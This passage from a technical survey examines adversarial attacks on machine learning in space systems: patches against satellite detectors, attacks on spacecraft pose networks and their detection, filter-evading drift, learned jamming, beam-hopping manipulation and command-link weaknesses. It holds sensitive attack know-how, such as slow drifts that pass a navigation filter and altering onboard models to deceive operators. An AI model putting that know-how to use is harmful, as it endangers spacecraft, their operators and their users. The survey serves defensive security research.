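For ships, optimisation seems to matter more. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) inserted patches into high-resolution overhead images and tested three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector. Optimised patches succeeded 49 to 58% of the time, and random ones 7 to 11%. Patches made for one size of detector worked on another 31 to 50% of the time, so keeping the exact model secret would help only partly. The smallest network was the easiest to fool and the middle one the hardest, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that patches work less well on large ships because they cover too little of the ship. They did not print any patches or test an onboard computer.

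A second sensor could catch some of these attacks. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a paper on cameras that watch for hostile uncrewed boats, printable hull patterns hid 18 to 23% of the boats that two camera detectors would otherwise have found. The boats still appeared on radar, and a radar track with no matching camera detection raised an alarm. A satellite operator could make a similar comparison with images from a radar satellite, if one had passed at about the same time.

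Fire detectors are a different target because they measure heat. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on nine OroraTech satellites. Its pixels are 200 metres wide, and many fires fill one pixel or less. A single pixel cannot show a detailed pattern, and ordinary paint would not imitate the heat of a fire. Someone who wanted a false wildfire alarm could light a real fire, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

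The cameras on these satellites have three infrared bands, but the detector uses uncalibrated data from only one to save time. The company aims to send alerts within ten minutes of a satellite passing over. Using the other two bands might make the detector harder to deceive, but could delay the alerts. Rötzer and colleagues did not test any attacks. Research on attacks against fire detectors has focused on other kinds of images. For instance, *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024) concerns smoke in images from cameras on the ground.

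### Resolution, weather and viewing angle

The size of a pattern on the ground depends on the camera's resolution. If a detector needed the same 100 by 100 pixels that Du and colleagues used against the cloud filter, the pattern would have to be this large:

| Camera | Pixel width | Side of the pattern | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-Sat-2 | about 5 m | 0.5 km | 0.25 km² |
| Images in the cloud study | 20 m | 2 km | 4 km² |
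| Φ-Sat-1 | 75 m | 7.5 km | 56 km² |
| OroraTech's fire satellites | 200 m | 20 km | 400 km² |

An attack on Φ-Sat-1 itself would therefore probably need a pattern larger than the often-quoted 4 square kilometres. For Φ-Sat-2, the pattern might fit on a group of large warehouse roofs. It would also hide less ground, because an image of 512 by 512 pixels covers about 6.6 square kilometres at Φ-Sat-2's resolution, compared with 105 at 20 metres per pixel.

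Patterns for cars have the opposite problem of being too small. The printed roof pattern is smaller than one pixel of Φ-Sat-2's camera. Even a satellite with 30-centimetre pixels would record it as a block of about four by three pixels, losing nearly all the detail that the optimisation produced.

The atmosphere also changes colours. In the cloud study, the team multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight at ground level and added random changes in brightness. But light also has to travel back up to the satellite, and air scatters short wavelengths most strongly. Two of the detector's three bands are blue, so the painted colours could look noticeably different from orbit. In digital tests of the car patterns, simulated rain, snow and fog reduced their effect in the car park from 88% to 77%. Bad conditions can also hurt the defender, however. With glare and spray, the share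 of boats that the sea-level cameras missed rose by up to 22 percentage points.

Viewing angle matters less for flat patterns on the ground than for patterns on a ship's hull. Seen from 30 degrees off vertical, a flat square looks about 13% shorter in one direction, but the usual map correction largely restores its shape. Glossy paint could still change in brightness as the Sun and satellite move. Du and colleagues simulated rotation and changes in brightness, but not tilt.

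### When plain camouflage is enough

An attacker who wants to hide one vehicle would usually do better to put it under a tarpaulin or in a shed. This also hides it from human analysts and any ordinary camera, and it doesn't require a copy of the model.

An optimised pattern makes more sense when the thing to hide is too large to cover or has to stay in use, such as a port. Du and colleagues' cloud pattern would hide a scene about 26 times its area by making the filter discard the whole image. But it would work only against satellites that filter images on board with a similar detector. Satellites that send down their images regardless of cloud, such as Sentinel-2, would photograph both the site and the several square kilometres of painted pattern. The attack would therefore be most useful when the operator depends on a single satellite and needs the image that day.

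## Camera navigation near other spacecraft and during landing

A mistake by a model that steers a spacecraft can cause a collision. The risk is greatest when one spacecraft approaches another to dock with it, repair it or remove it from orbit. The approaching spacecraft has to know the other's pose, meaning its relative position and orientation. Working this out, here from camera images, is called pose estimation. ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) describes laboratory tests of two camera systems meant to guide a servicing vehicle from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres of its target.

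Some targets have lights around their docking ports or transmit telemetry to help an approaching spacecraft. Renaut, of the German Aerospace Center, calls targets that do neither, such as debris and dead satellites, non-cooperative and notes that they may also be tumbling. The approaching spacecraft has to estimate their pose on board because it must react in real time. If it is 10 metres away and closing at 0.1 metres per second, it has 100 seconds to detect an error, and it may have no contact with the ground during that time.

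### From an image to a manoeuvre

The camera takes an image, and a neural network estimates the pose. A navigation filter combines the estimate with earlier ones and with readings from other sensors. The guidance software compares the result with the planned path, and the control software fires the thrusters. The next image shows where the spacecraft ended up.

One camera can measure distance because engineers usually know the target's shape. If the target is *W* metres wide and appears *w* pixels wide, its distance is roughly

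Z = f · W / w

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a target 4 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres appears 200 pixels wide. If a shadow hides one edge and the network measures only 180 pixels, it places the target 22 metres away.

Such shadows are common in orbit, where no air scatters light into the dark areas. *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations* (Khalil, Wang and Aouf, 2026) describes a docking test under an artificial sun in which more than 30% of the pixels in ordinary colour images were saturated.

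Real photographs of targets in orbit are scarce, so engineers train networks mostly on computer-generated images. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) describes SPEED+, a widely used collection with about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango. SPEED+ also has 9,531 real images, all of a laboratory mock-up lit to imitate either direct sunlight or light reflected from the Earth. A network trained mostly on synthetic images may make large errors in orbit even without an attack, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack or an unfamiliar reflection caused an error.

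### Attacks on the pose network

In *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of altering images to mislead a pose-estimation network. One repeats the fast gradient method in several small steps. Another, AdvGAN, trains a second network to generate the alterations. The third, which worked best, uses optimisation to search for the most damaging alteration. Khadka and colleagues also examined existing and emerging defences and concluded that the model was still vulnerable.

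A group led by Nabil Aouf at City, University of London, then used ESA funding to study how such attacks affect a spacecraft's approach to another spacecraft. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) describe *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* as the first work on attacks against spacecraft pose estimation, although Khadka and colleagues had published three years earlier. They generated 32,500 images of the satellite Jason-1 at distances of about 60 to 10 metres and trained a network on 80% of them. For each image, the network produced three numbers for position and six for orientation. Its average errors on the remaining images were 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

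The attacker had full knowledge of the pose network and used the one-step fast gradient method described earlier. Position errors grew with the attack strength ε, while orientation errors stayed fairly stable up to ε = 0.1 and rose sharply at around 0.3. The paper charts these errors without stating their values, so its simulated approaches better indicate the harm.

In these simulations, a simple guidance program moved the camera from 60 metres to a point 10 metres from the satellite. The attack altered 5, 10, 15 or 20 images in a row, starting at one of six distances. It counted as a success if the camera missed its end point, with a tolerance of one metre. Five altered images caused a miss in only 1 of 30 cases, but 20 caused a miss in 19 of 30. Sorted by attack strength, the results look like this, alongside those of a detector that the team also built:

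| Attack strength ε | Shift on a 0–255 brightness scale | Approaches that missed, of 24 | Detector accuracy, synthetic images | Detector accuracy, laboratory images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 3 | 0 | 97.67% | 90.44% |
| 0.05 | about 13 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.1 | about 26 | 2 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.3 | about 77 | 13 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | about 128 | 13 | 100% | 100% |

The attack at 0.05 caused five times as many misses as the one at 0.1, so chance or some detail of the simulation probably affected individual results. The two strongest settings change pixels so much that a person would easily notice.

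The simulation probably also overstates the danger. The guidance program calculated the camera's next position directly from each unfiltered estimate, so an error could displace the camera at once, whereas a real spacecraft has to accelerate. The program also moved the camera about a metre per image, so the whole approach took about 50 images, and the longest attack covered 40% of the approach.

### The attack detector

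The detector examines how the pose network produced its output. Near its end, the network condenses each image into 1,000 numbers. A method called SHAP estimates how much each number contributed to each of the nine outputs, which gives a table of 9,000 values. A second network learned to distinguish the tables of normal images from those of attacked ones. Applying SHAP to the 1,000 numbers instead of the image's more than one million values saves a lot of computation.

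According to the paper, the second network takes the nine outputs for a single image as its input sequence. It does not compare one image with the next, although the university's summary on Research Plus describes it as finding inconsistencies over time. A filter that compares successive images could therefore add useful information.

Wang, Aouf and colleagues report average accuracies of 99.21% on synthetic images and 96.29% on photographs of a one-ninth-scale mock-up. These figures match averages over only the three weakest of the five attack strengths. The averages over all five would be 99.52% and 97.78%. These accuracies include correct decisions on normal images, so they are not the share of attacks caught.

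The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, but the results suggest that it was low. At the highest strength, the detector classified every synthetic image correctly, so it raised no false alarms on the normal images in those runs, which numbered roughly 3,000 based on the test's settings. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%, or three or four false alarms an hour for a camera that takes one image per second.

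Most of the errors at the lowest strength were therefore probably missed attacks. In the laboratory test, where about 70% of the images were attacked, the detector would have missed about 13% of the attacks at that strength. Attacks that weak never made the simulated approach miss, so failing to detect them may matter little. However, weak attacks had a larger effect on position in the laboratory photographs, and the team did not simulate approaches with those.

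The more serious limitation is that the attacker did not know about the detector. The attack only tried to increase the pose error, and the detector had trained on the same kind of attack at the same five strengths. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for changes that increase the pose error without triggering an alarm, but Wang, Aouf and colleagues did not test this. They note that a spacecraft still needs a way to correct its pose after an alarm.

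Khalil and colleagues, from the same group, propose a design whose outputs are easier to check, partly because networks that output a pose directly are vulnerable to attack. Their network only finds known points on the target, such as corners. A geometric calculation then tries many small sets of these points and keeps the pose that agrees with the most points. Displacing a few points therefore has little effect, and an attacker would have to move most of them as if the whole target had turned or shifted. In simulated docking under difficult lighting, position errors stayed below 0.30% and rotation errors below 1.14 degrees, but these figures don't measure accuracy under attack.

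### What a physical attack would need

The laboratory photographs showed a real object, but the attack on them was digital. After taking the pictures, the team replaced the background with black and altered the pixels. To do the same in orbit, an attacker would need access to the image data as it passes from the camera to the network.

Without that access, the attacker would have to change the target's surface or lighting. A pattern on the surface could alter only the target's part of the image, while the digital attack also changed the black sky around it. The pattern would have to keep working as the target's width in the image grew sixfold between 60 and 10 metres, and as sunlight and shadow moved across it. Someone would also have to apply it before launch, which rules out most existing debris, but a government could put one on a new satellite that it wanted to protect from inspection.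 In a servicing mission, the satellite's owner wants the approach to succeed, so a hostile pattern would more likely come from a supplier.

A bright lamp or laser could blind the camera more easily than it could create a particular false pose. By analogy with research on boats, patterns would probably also make a pose network fail more easily than they would steer it to a chosen answer. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, printable hull patterns hid some hostile boats from the detector but never made it report a harmless type of boat.

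Wang, Aouf and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical patches increased the errors of visual odometry, which uses a camera to track a vehicle's own movement. They say that physical attacks on spacecraft pose estimation remain to be explored. For the related task of finding a spacecraft in an image, *A Filtering Algorithm for Spacecraft Detection to Resist Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against patches. But no one appears to have tested patches or hostile lights on a mock-up with a pose network in control.

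*Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes TRON, where two robotic arms move a camera and a mock-up relative to each other, and the German facility EPOS, which covers distances from 25 metres to contact. Researchers could attach a printed adversarial pattern to a mock-up at either facility and measure its effect on camera navigation throughout an approach.

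### What a filter stops and what it follows

A navigation filter predicts the next measurement from the spacecraft's last position and its movement since then. If the camera's answer is too far from the prediction, the filter rejects it. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the camera's answer:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

Suppose the camera takes one image per second, *K* is 0.2, and the filter rejects differences of more than 1.5 metres. Suppose the filter also knows the spacecraft's own movement exactly, and the camera has no error apart from the attack. An attacker adds 6 metres to the measured distance, either all at once or by 0.1 metres per image.

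| Attack | False distance added | Difference from prediction | Filter's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6 m | 6 m, rejected | 0 m |
| Drift, image 1 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.02 m |
| Drift, image 10 | 1 m | 0.45 m | 0.64 m |
| Drift, image 30 | 3 m | 0.5 m | 2.6 m |
| Drift, image 60 | 6 m | 0.5 m | 5.6 m |

The filter blocks the sudden error completely but follows almost all of the drift. A spacecraft set to hold its position 10 metres from the target would be only 4.4 metres away after a minute. The difference between the measurement and the prediction settles at the drift per image divided by *K*, so this filter accepts any steady drift below 0.3 metres per image. A smaller *K* or a tighter limit would catch slower drifts, but with a smaller *K* the filter would correct its own errors more slowly, and with a tighter limit it would reject more good images.

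Real filters are harder to fool than this one because they also estimate speed. A target that seems to recede at 0.1 metres per second when neither spacecraft has fired its thrusters would be suspicious. The attacker would have to introduce the drift more gradually or time it to coincide with a manoeuvre. They would also need to control the direction and size of each error, whereas the City attack only made the errors as large as it could.

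Some navigation filters adjust how much weight they give camera measurements. *Leveraging neural network uncertainty in adaptive unscented Kalman Filter* (Pasqualetto Cassinis, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the pose network's own uncertainty to do this. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025) adapts its filter to uncertain camera measurements for an approach to the dead satellite Envisat. Giving less weight to uncertain measurements should help with glare and shadow, but it may not help against an attack that makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

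### When a second sensor disagrees

A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would reveal the drift in the example. An alarm set to go off when the lidar and the filtered camera estimate differed by more than a metre would go off at the 14th image. Paint that causes errors in the camera estimate would probably have little effect on the lidar's distance readings. However, Khalil and colleagues give the power consumption of lidar and radar as a reason to navigate by camera, so the small satellites that most need a second sensor may not have enough power for one.

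Extra sensors also add little protection if the software simply combines their readings. McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026), in *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*, tested this in an emulated satellite running NASA's core Flight System. The satellite had three star trackers, which work out its orientation from images of the stars, and malicious software controlled one. A limit checker switched off any tracker whose readings changed too much or too little from one second to the next. The malicious tracker changed its readings by an amount halfway between the two limits.

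With one bad tracker, the satellite never reached its intended orientation, even though the other two were working correctly. Its total error over the manoeuvre was about 5 units normally, 74 to 157 with one bad tracker among three, and 161 to 230 when its only tracker was bad. Tightening the checker's limits caused failures even without an attack. At one strict setting, the checker switched off working trackers during a normal turn, and the total error rose to about 169.

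McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the trackers with one another would have exposed this attack. That would have worked only because two of the three had not been compromised. With just a camera and a lidar, the software can detect that one of them is wrong but not which one, so it has to rely on fixed rules.

### Aborting an approach and its costs

A spacecraft can carry rules that its model cannot override, such as a maximum speed for each distance, a corridor for the approach, and a limit on how many images in a row the filter may reject. If the spacecraft breaks a rule, simpler software stops the approach and moves the spacecraft away along a path calculated in advance. This defence works against many kinds of error because it does not depend on identifying the cause. But rules that rely on a position the attacker has falsified fail along with the model, so at least some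 of them need an independent sensor.

ADRAS-J, which the company Astroscale built to inspect a discarded Japanese rocket stage, has used this kind of protection in orbit. In July 2024 it was circling the stage at 50 metres, navigating with lidar. About a third of the way round, according to Astroscale, an unexpected attitude anomaly triggered an automatic abort and the spacecraft moved away safely. SpaceNews reported that engineers had found the cause. Via Satellite (2024) reported in December that ADRAS-J came within about 15 metres on a later approach before its collision-avoidance system triggered another abort. Astroscale acknowledges that the spacecraft never reached the point from which future missions are meant to begin capturing debris. Nothing suggests that either abort involved an attack.

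An attacker who wants to stop a mission could therefore try to cause aborts instead of a collision. Causing an abort is easier because any large or obvious error is enough. Each abort uses propellant and time, and some missions have little time. In 2026, for example, the company Katalyst tried to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope, which was expected to fall out of orbit within months. *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026) reports that the attempt ended because two of the servicing spacecraft's three reaction wheels failed. A series of aborts could also have used up the time available to reach the telescope.

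False alarms do the same harm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of images, and the camera takes one image per second during an hour-long approach. If a single flag triggers an abort and false alarms are independent, about 97% of approaches will be aborted. Requiring three flags in a row would nearly eliminate these aborts and delay the response by two seconds, in which a spacecraft closing at 0.1 metres per second would travel 0.2 metres. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because consecutive images look alike and may cause the same mistake.

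The spacecraft could also switch to conventional image processing and continue, but this might fail to detect the target when the lighting is worst. In *Robust and Accurate Pose Estimation for In-Space Robotic Manufacturing* (2026), a learned method detected 99% of markers that were partly out of view, underexposed or affected by glare or shadow, while conventional methods detected 64%.

A lander often cannot retreat, so its fallback has to be another way of landing. If noise similar to what Thummala and colleagues added to Mars footage had made Perseverance's camera system unusable, the rover could still have landed, but with a much higher risk of failure. A false alarm that switched the system off would also have endangered the mission.

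## Radio links, contact gaps and command access

Switching off a faulty model may keep a spacecraft safe for the moment, but engineers need the radio to find out what went wrong and repair it. The radio link has three roles that papers on attacks tend to merge:

- Radio signals can be a model's input, for example when the model chooses frequencies to avoid jamming.
- The link carries commands and software, including new models.
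- The link gives operators their only view of what a model has done.

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can interfere with a model's input. Sending a command that the spacecraft accepts usually requires a secret key or an operator's account. Hiding the model's mistakes requires control over the data that reaches the ground.

### Jammers that learn

A radio can escape an ordinary jammer by switching to another frequency. In learned anti-jamming, a model decides when to switch and to which frequency. It usually learns by reinforcement. It tries different channels, receives a reward for each successful transmission, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing the next channel from recent observations. A jammer that can predict those choices can attack the policy as well as the signal. Jamming also affects the model's observations, so it can change what the model learns.

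Satellites in low Earth orbit are exposed to jamming because their paths are predictable and their antennas receive signals from a wide area. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) explains that a single satellite struggles to separate a jammer from a legitimate transmitter nearby. Seen from 550 kilometres up, two transmitters 5 kilometres apart are separated by only about half a degree. The paper proposes linking several satellites to form one widely spread antenna that cancels the jammer's signal.

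In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) simulated a jammer that targets the policy. At each step, the victim chose one of 16 channels, two of which were good, and it found a good one more than 85% of the time. The jammer could block one channel per step. Random jamming would have hit the victim's channel about 6% of the time and lowered the success rate only to about 80%.

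The jammer first listened and trained its own model to predict the victim's choices. Once it attacked, the victim's success rate was 20% or less about 80% of the time. When the victim began to develop a new policy, the jammer stopped transmitting, which made the victim more likely to return to its old policy, which the jammer could already beat. Even when the jammer could transmit in at most 30% of the steps, the victim succeeded only 34.6% of the time.

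The simulation did not use satellite channels, and it assumed that the jammer could tell whether each transmission had succeeded. That could be difficult with a satellite, because a ground station's antenna sends most of its power upwards. Contact windows also limit how long the jammer can listen. A full cycle of listening and attacking lasted 2,000 steps. If each step took 10 milliseconds, a cycle would take 20 seconds and fit into a ten-minute window. With one-second steps, it would take 33 minutes and need four such windows.

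An old defence is to make the victim's choice of channel less predictable. *Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios* (2013) proposed adding randomness to hide what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues tried choosing at random among several promising channels, and switching between two policies trained to behave differently. They report significant improvements, but choosing at random sometimes misses the best channel when nobody is jamming. *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (2022) describes a different defence, in which the transmitter deliberately makes a few wrong choices to poison the jammer's training data.

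A satellite operator would also have to decide whether the policy should keep learning in orbit. Continued learning lets the policy adapt, but it uses more computing power and lets a jammer influence its training. A fixed policy avoids both problems, but the jammer can study it for months.

### Misleading a satellite with ordinary traffic

The strongest evidence from a simulated satellite network comes from *JANUS* (Aviv, Idan and colleagues, 2026), which attacked beam hopping without jamming. In beam hopping, a satellite with too few radio beams to cover its whole service area moves them between smaller areas, called cells, according to demand. Every 20 milliseconds, the simulated satellite chose up to five of its 19 cells to serve.

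The attacker used hacked user terminals to send ordinary data to cells other than the victim's. This raised demand in those cells, so the scheduler, which assigns the beams, left out the victim's cell more often. Without an attack, a learned scheduler left out the victim's cell in about 25% of decisions. The share rose to 67% with 0.2 gigabits per second of extra traffic and to 92% with 5 gigabits per second. At the simulated limit of 25 megabits per second per terminal, those amounts would take at least 8 and 200 terminals, respectively.

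A conventional scheduler that ranked cells by fixed rules did no better: it left out the victim in 98.7% of decisions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attacker could use as much traffic as it needed against the conventional scheduler. Half of the successful attacks needed no more than 0.44 gigabits per second, but a tenth needed at least 65.9. Still, the result suggests the main weakness is relying on demand that outsiders can create, whether or not the scheduler uses machine learning.

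Keeping the learned scheduler secret offered little protection. Aviv and colleagues estimated traffic from outside and planned attacks on substitute schedulers they had trained. Over 15 consecutive decisions, these attacks excluded the victim 59% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks planned on the real scheduler with the same traffic estimates.

In *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose attacks on another simulated scheduler. They used the fast gradient sign method and two stronger versions of it to change the scheduler's estimates of signal strength by up to 10%. The changes barely affected the scheduler's reward, a combined score for its performance.

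| Experiment | Attacker's method | Satellite setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Learned jamming | None | Success fell from over 85% to 20% or less, most of the time |
| Aviv and colleagues | Ordinary traffic from hacked terminals | Simulated | Victim left out in 67 to 92% of decisions, against 25% normally |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gradient attacks on signal estimates | Simulated | Reward almost unchanged |

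The contrast between the two satellite experiments suggests but does not prove that tailored attacks are stronger. Zheng and colleagues altered a different input, and a 10% change in signal strength is only about 0.4 decibels, less than heavy rain can cause at the same frequency. They also measured the scheduler's overall performance, which might hardly change if one cell lost service.

Aviv and colleagues' best defence reserved two of the five beams for cells that had waited longest. It cut the attack's success rate over 15 decisions from 92% to 50% against the learned scheduler and from nearly 100% to 24% against the conventional one. They did not test attackers who had adapted to the defence.

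### What encryption and authentication leave open

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the receiver check that the sender had a secret key and that nobody has changed the message since. Both are essential for commands, but neither can show that an authorised message is harmless.

| Attack | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger forges a command | Yes, if the key is secret and the check is sound |
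| A stranger records a real command and sends it again | Only if each command works once or expires |
| A jammer drowns out the signal | No |
| A customer's hacked terminal creates false demand | No, because the terminal is authorised |
| A thief uses an operator's account to upload a harmful model | No, because the control centre authenticates it |
| A hacked payload sends commands inside the satellite | Not if only the radio checks them |

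Many small satellites do not reliably check that commands are authentic. In *SATBLEED*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined commercial communication modules from three suppliers. They found commands that an eavesdropper could record and reuse, authentication codes that were too short, and firmware updates without signatures. The worst flaw, which they named SatBleed, arose because one supplier used the same module in satellites and ground stations. An attacker could imitate a satellite and get a ground station to reveal the key that authenticates commands.

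Planta and colleagues looked for affected satellites in public radio recordings. They identified 64 active missions that appeared to use the module and inferred that at least 28 were vulnerable to takeover. They call this a lower bound because encrypted or compressed signals hid the evidence for some missions. However, the estimate assumes that the operators used the supplier's ground station and ran firmware similar to the version tested, so the true number could be lower. The team did not transmit to any satellite in orbit.

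Contact windows offer some protection against guessing a short authentication code. Planta and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a fast link could forge one 32-bit code in under ten hours of transmission. At 30 minutes of contact a day, ten hours of transmission would take 20 days. They consider such guessing generally infeasible on a slow link. A longer code is a better defence than limited contact time, because extra ground stations or satellites with the same key would give the attacker more time to transmit.

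A 2023 exercise showed what an intruder could do after getting past such checks. ESA invited a team from Thales to attack OPS-SAT, the experimental satellite that also carried the SmartCam network. According to Thales, the team started with an ordinary application user's access, then exploited weaknesses to introduce malicious code. This let them alter camera images and hide chosen areas while concealing what they had done. The exercise is evidence about access and concealment, but not about attacks on a neural network, because the team altered the images directly.

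Planta and colleagues note that some of the radio module's services on OPS-SAT were open to unauthenticated attackers, so fixing the satellite's main computer would still have left them a way in. They recommend that the device carrying out a command should check the command's signature, so that a hacked component elsewhere cannot issue orders. By the same logic, the payload computer should itself check a new model before loading it.

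Data sent down from a satellite also needs authentication. *Firefly*, a 2023 study by Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, described radio overshadowing, in which an attacker sends a ground station a stronger signal than the satellite's. The station records the attacker's data as if it had come from the satellite. Shigol and colleagues mention false fire detections from the MODIS instruments on NASA satellites as an example of sensor spoofing. Computers on the ground turn MODIS data into fire alerts, so this attack would not affect an onboard model. But if a satellite detects fires itself and sends down only short alerts, an attacker could forge an alert without producing a convincing image.

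### From a wrong output to a repair

Contact windows limit how quickly operators can respond to a bad model. Suppose a satellite has a ten-minute window every eight hours, and its model starts making obvious mistakes just after one ends. The operators must replace the model, which is 2.98 megabytes, the size of Zheng and colleagues' scheduler, over a 9,600-bit-per-second command link. Planta and colleagues cite a commercial command radio that works at this rate and at 1,200 bits per second.

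| Time since the first mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | The satellite sends down the first wrong outputs |
| 14 hours | An analyst notices them |
| 16 hours | Operators switch off the model and request its hash and error logs |
| 24 hours | Having confirmed that the file has changed, they start uploading a new copy |
| 56 hours | The upload finishes in its fifth window |
| 64 hours | Test results reach the ground and operators restore the service |

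The analyst needs only six hours in this example, but the whole repair takes more than two and a half days. A satellite that makes twelve acquisitions a day, like Φ-Sat-2, would process eight with the faulty model before the operators switched it off, and would lose another 24 while waiting for the repair.

The delay depends heavily on the model's size and the speed of the uplink:

| Model | Size | Upload at 1,200 bit/s | At 9,600 bit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
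|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1 | 2.1 MB | 24 windows | 3 windows | 17 seconds |
| Zheng and colleagues' scheduler | 2.98 MB | 34 windows | 5 windows | 24 seconds |
| The image classifier from the bit-flip attack | 12 MB | 130 windows | 17 windows | 93 seconds |

These figures exclude lost packets and time for other commands, so real uploads would take longer. With a protected copy of the model on board, operators in the example could order a reload at 16 hours and see test results at 24 hours. More ground stations would shorten every step, and a faster uplink would help if the satellite's radio supported one.

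Finding the mistake can take much longer than repairing it. If the model fails only on images of one port, the next routine check might be a month away, by which time the satellite would have made about 360 acquisitions. The downlink also limits what engineers can inspect. Joukhadar and colleagues' satellite can return 1 megabyte a day, so downloading a 12-megabyte model would take 12 days. Engineers could instead download a 32-byte cryptographic hash, which would show whether the file had changed but not what the change did.

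Engineers must also be able to trust the telemetry. Planta and colleagues describe how malware could imitate the power system's messages inside a satellite, or alter its telemetry, so that extra power use looked like an ageing battery. They did not test this attack. Engineers might detect the deception by comparing the reported battery level with independent evidence, such as how long the satellite can operate in the Earth's shadow.

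### Whether an intruder needs to attack the model

Someone with command access could delete the onboard model, drain the battery or point the satellite away from its target. An intruder who only wants to stop a mission seems to have no need for adversarial machine learning, and Thummala and colleagues expect blunt methods to be more attractive.

An attacker who wants to deceive the operators has reason to alter the model rather than delete it. Deleting the model in the example above would prevent about 32 acquisitions and alert the satellite's owners. Changing the model so that it misses one kind of ship could affect its output for months, because it would still run on time and produce normal results for most images. If engineers did notice errors, they might blame radiation, poor lighting or a bad training set.

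The evidence for this reply is indirect. The OPS-SAT exercise supports the idea that an intruder can alter a satellite's data and hide the activity. In McAmis and colleagues' star-tracker experiment, false readings got past a limit checker. But neither test involved an altered neural network. No one appears to have published an experiment in which they changed a model on a working satellite and measured how long its operators took to notice.

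The OPS-SAT exercise also weakens the reply, because it shows that ordinary malware can be subtle. An intruder who can hide an area by editing images does not have to retrain a model to miss it. Changing the model does have advantages, since no malicious program has to keep running and engineers cannot tell what a network will do by reading its weights. However, if operators have recorded the model file's hash, checking it would reveal any later change. The reply is therefore most convincing when operators do not check the file, or when someone corrupted the model before the operators recorded its hash.

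The objection does not apply to attackers without command access. Someone who can only jam a signal, paint a roof or control a few hundred hacked terminals cannot delete the model, so misleading it may be their best option.

### Attacks on the space sector so far

No publicly known incident has targeted an onboard model. Most of the many recorded attacks on the space sector have been against companies, agencies and ground equipment.

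In the best-known case, attackers disabled modems that customers used to reach a Viasat satellite in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. The Center for Security Studies' *Hacking the Cosmos* covers later operations connected with the war, up to September 2024. Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks* gives the total as 124 operations against 57 organisations. The Jerusalem Post reports that a later study from the same centre counted 237 operations linked to the Israel-Hamas war, a third of them during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran.

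Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 operations in 2025. According to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, none affected a satellite in orbit. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) identifies at least 25 more between 28 February and 30 April 2026 and says this is probably an undercount. Some of the periods overlap, so the totals should not be added.

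Poirier's count comes from Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources, so it is likely to include attacks that hackers want to publicise. It would probably miss a quiet change to a surveillance satellite's model, which both the attacker and the owner might keep secret. The count is therefore better evidence that ground systems are attacked frequently than that nobody has tampered with a model.

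CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* says that Russia, Iran and others have used jamming and spoofing at scale, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used jamming to target a learned policy on a satellite.

Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick staff into giving attackers access, seems a likely route to command access. According to an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs*, it was the first step in even the handful of more sophisticated campaigns against the sector that Space ISAC, an industry group that shares threat information, had identified in the past year. Encrypting the radio link does not help if the attacker is using an operator's account. Requiring a second person to approve each model upload would make one stolen account less useful.

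## Training data, model updates and shared software

An attacker who tampers with the training data or software doesn't need access to the radio link, because the operators will sign the model, upload it and switch it on themselves. Requiring two people to approve the upload doesn't help if someone corrupted the model months earlier.

A new satellite has not taken any pictures yet, so engineers usually start with public images from other satellites or with computer-generated scenes. They train a network on the ground, compress it to fit the flight computer, and load it before launch or upload it later. They may then have to retrain it. Lin and colleagues point out that a fixed model can't keep up with growing vegetation or retreating snow, and that the signs of a fault vary between satellites and between phases of a mission. Wang notes that sensors also age.

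| Stage | What an attacker could corrupt | Why it might go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting public or synthetic data | Images, labels, or the program that draws the scenes | Projects often reuse data without checking each record |
| Training on the ground | Training software, settings, or a downloaded starting model | Accuracy on ordinary data can stay the same |
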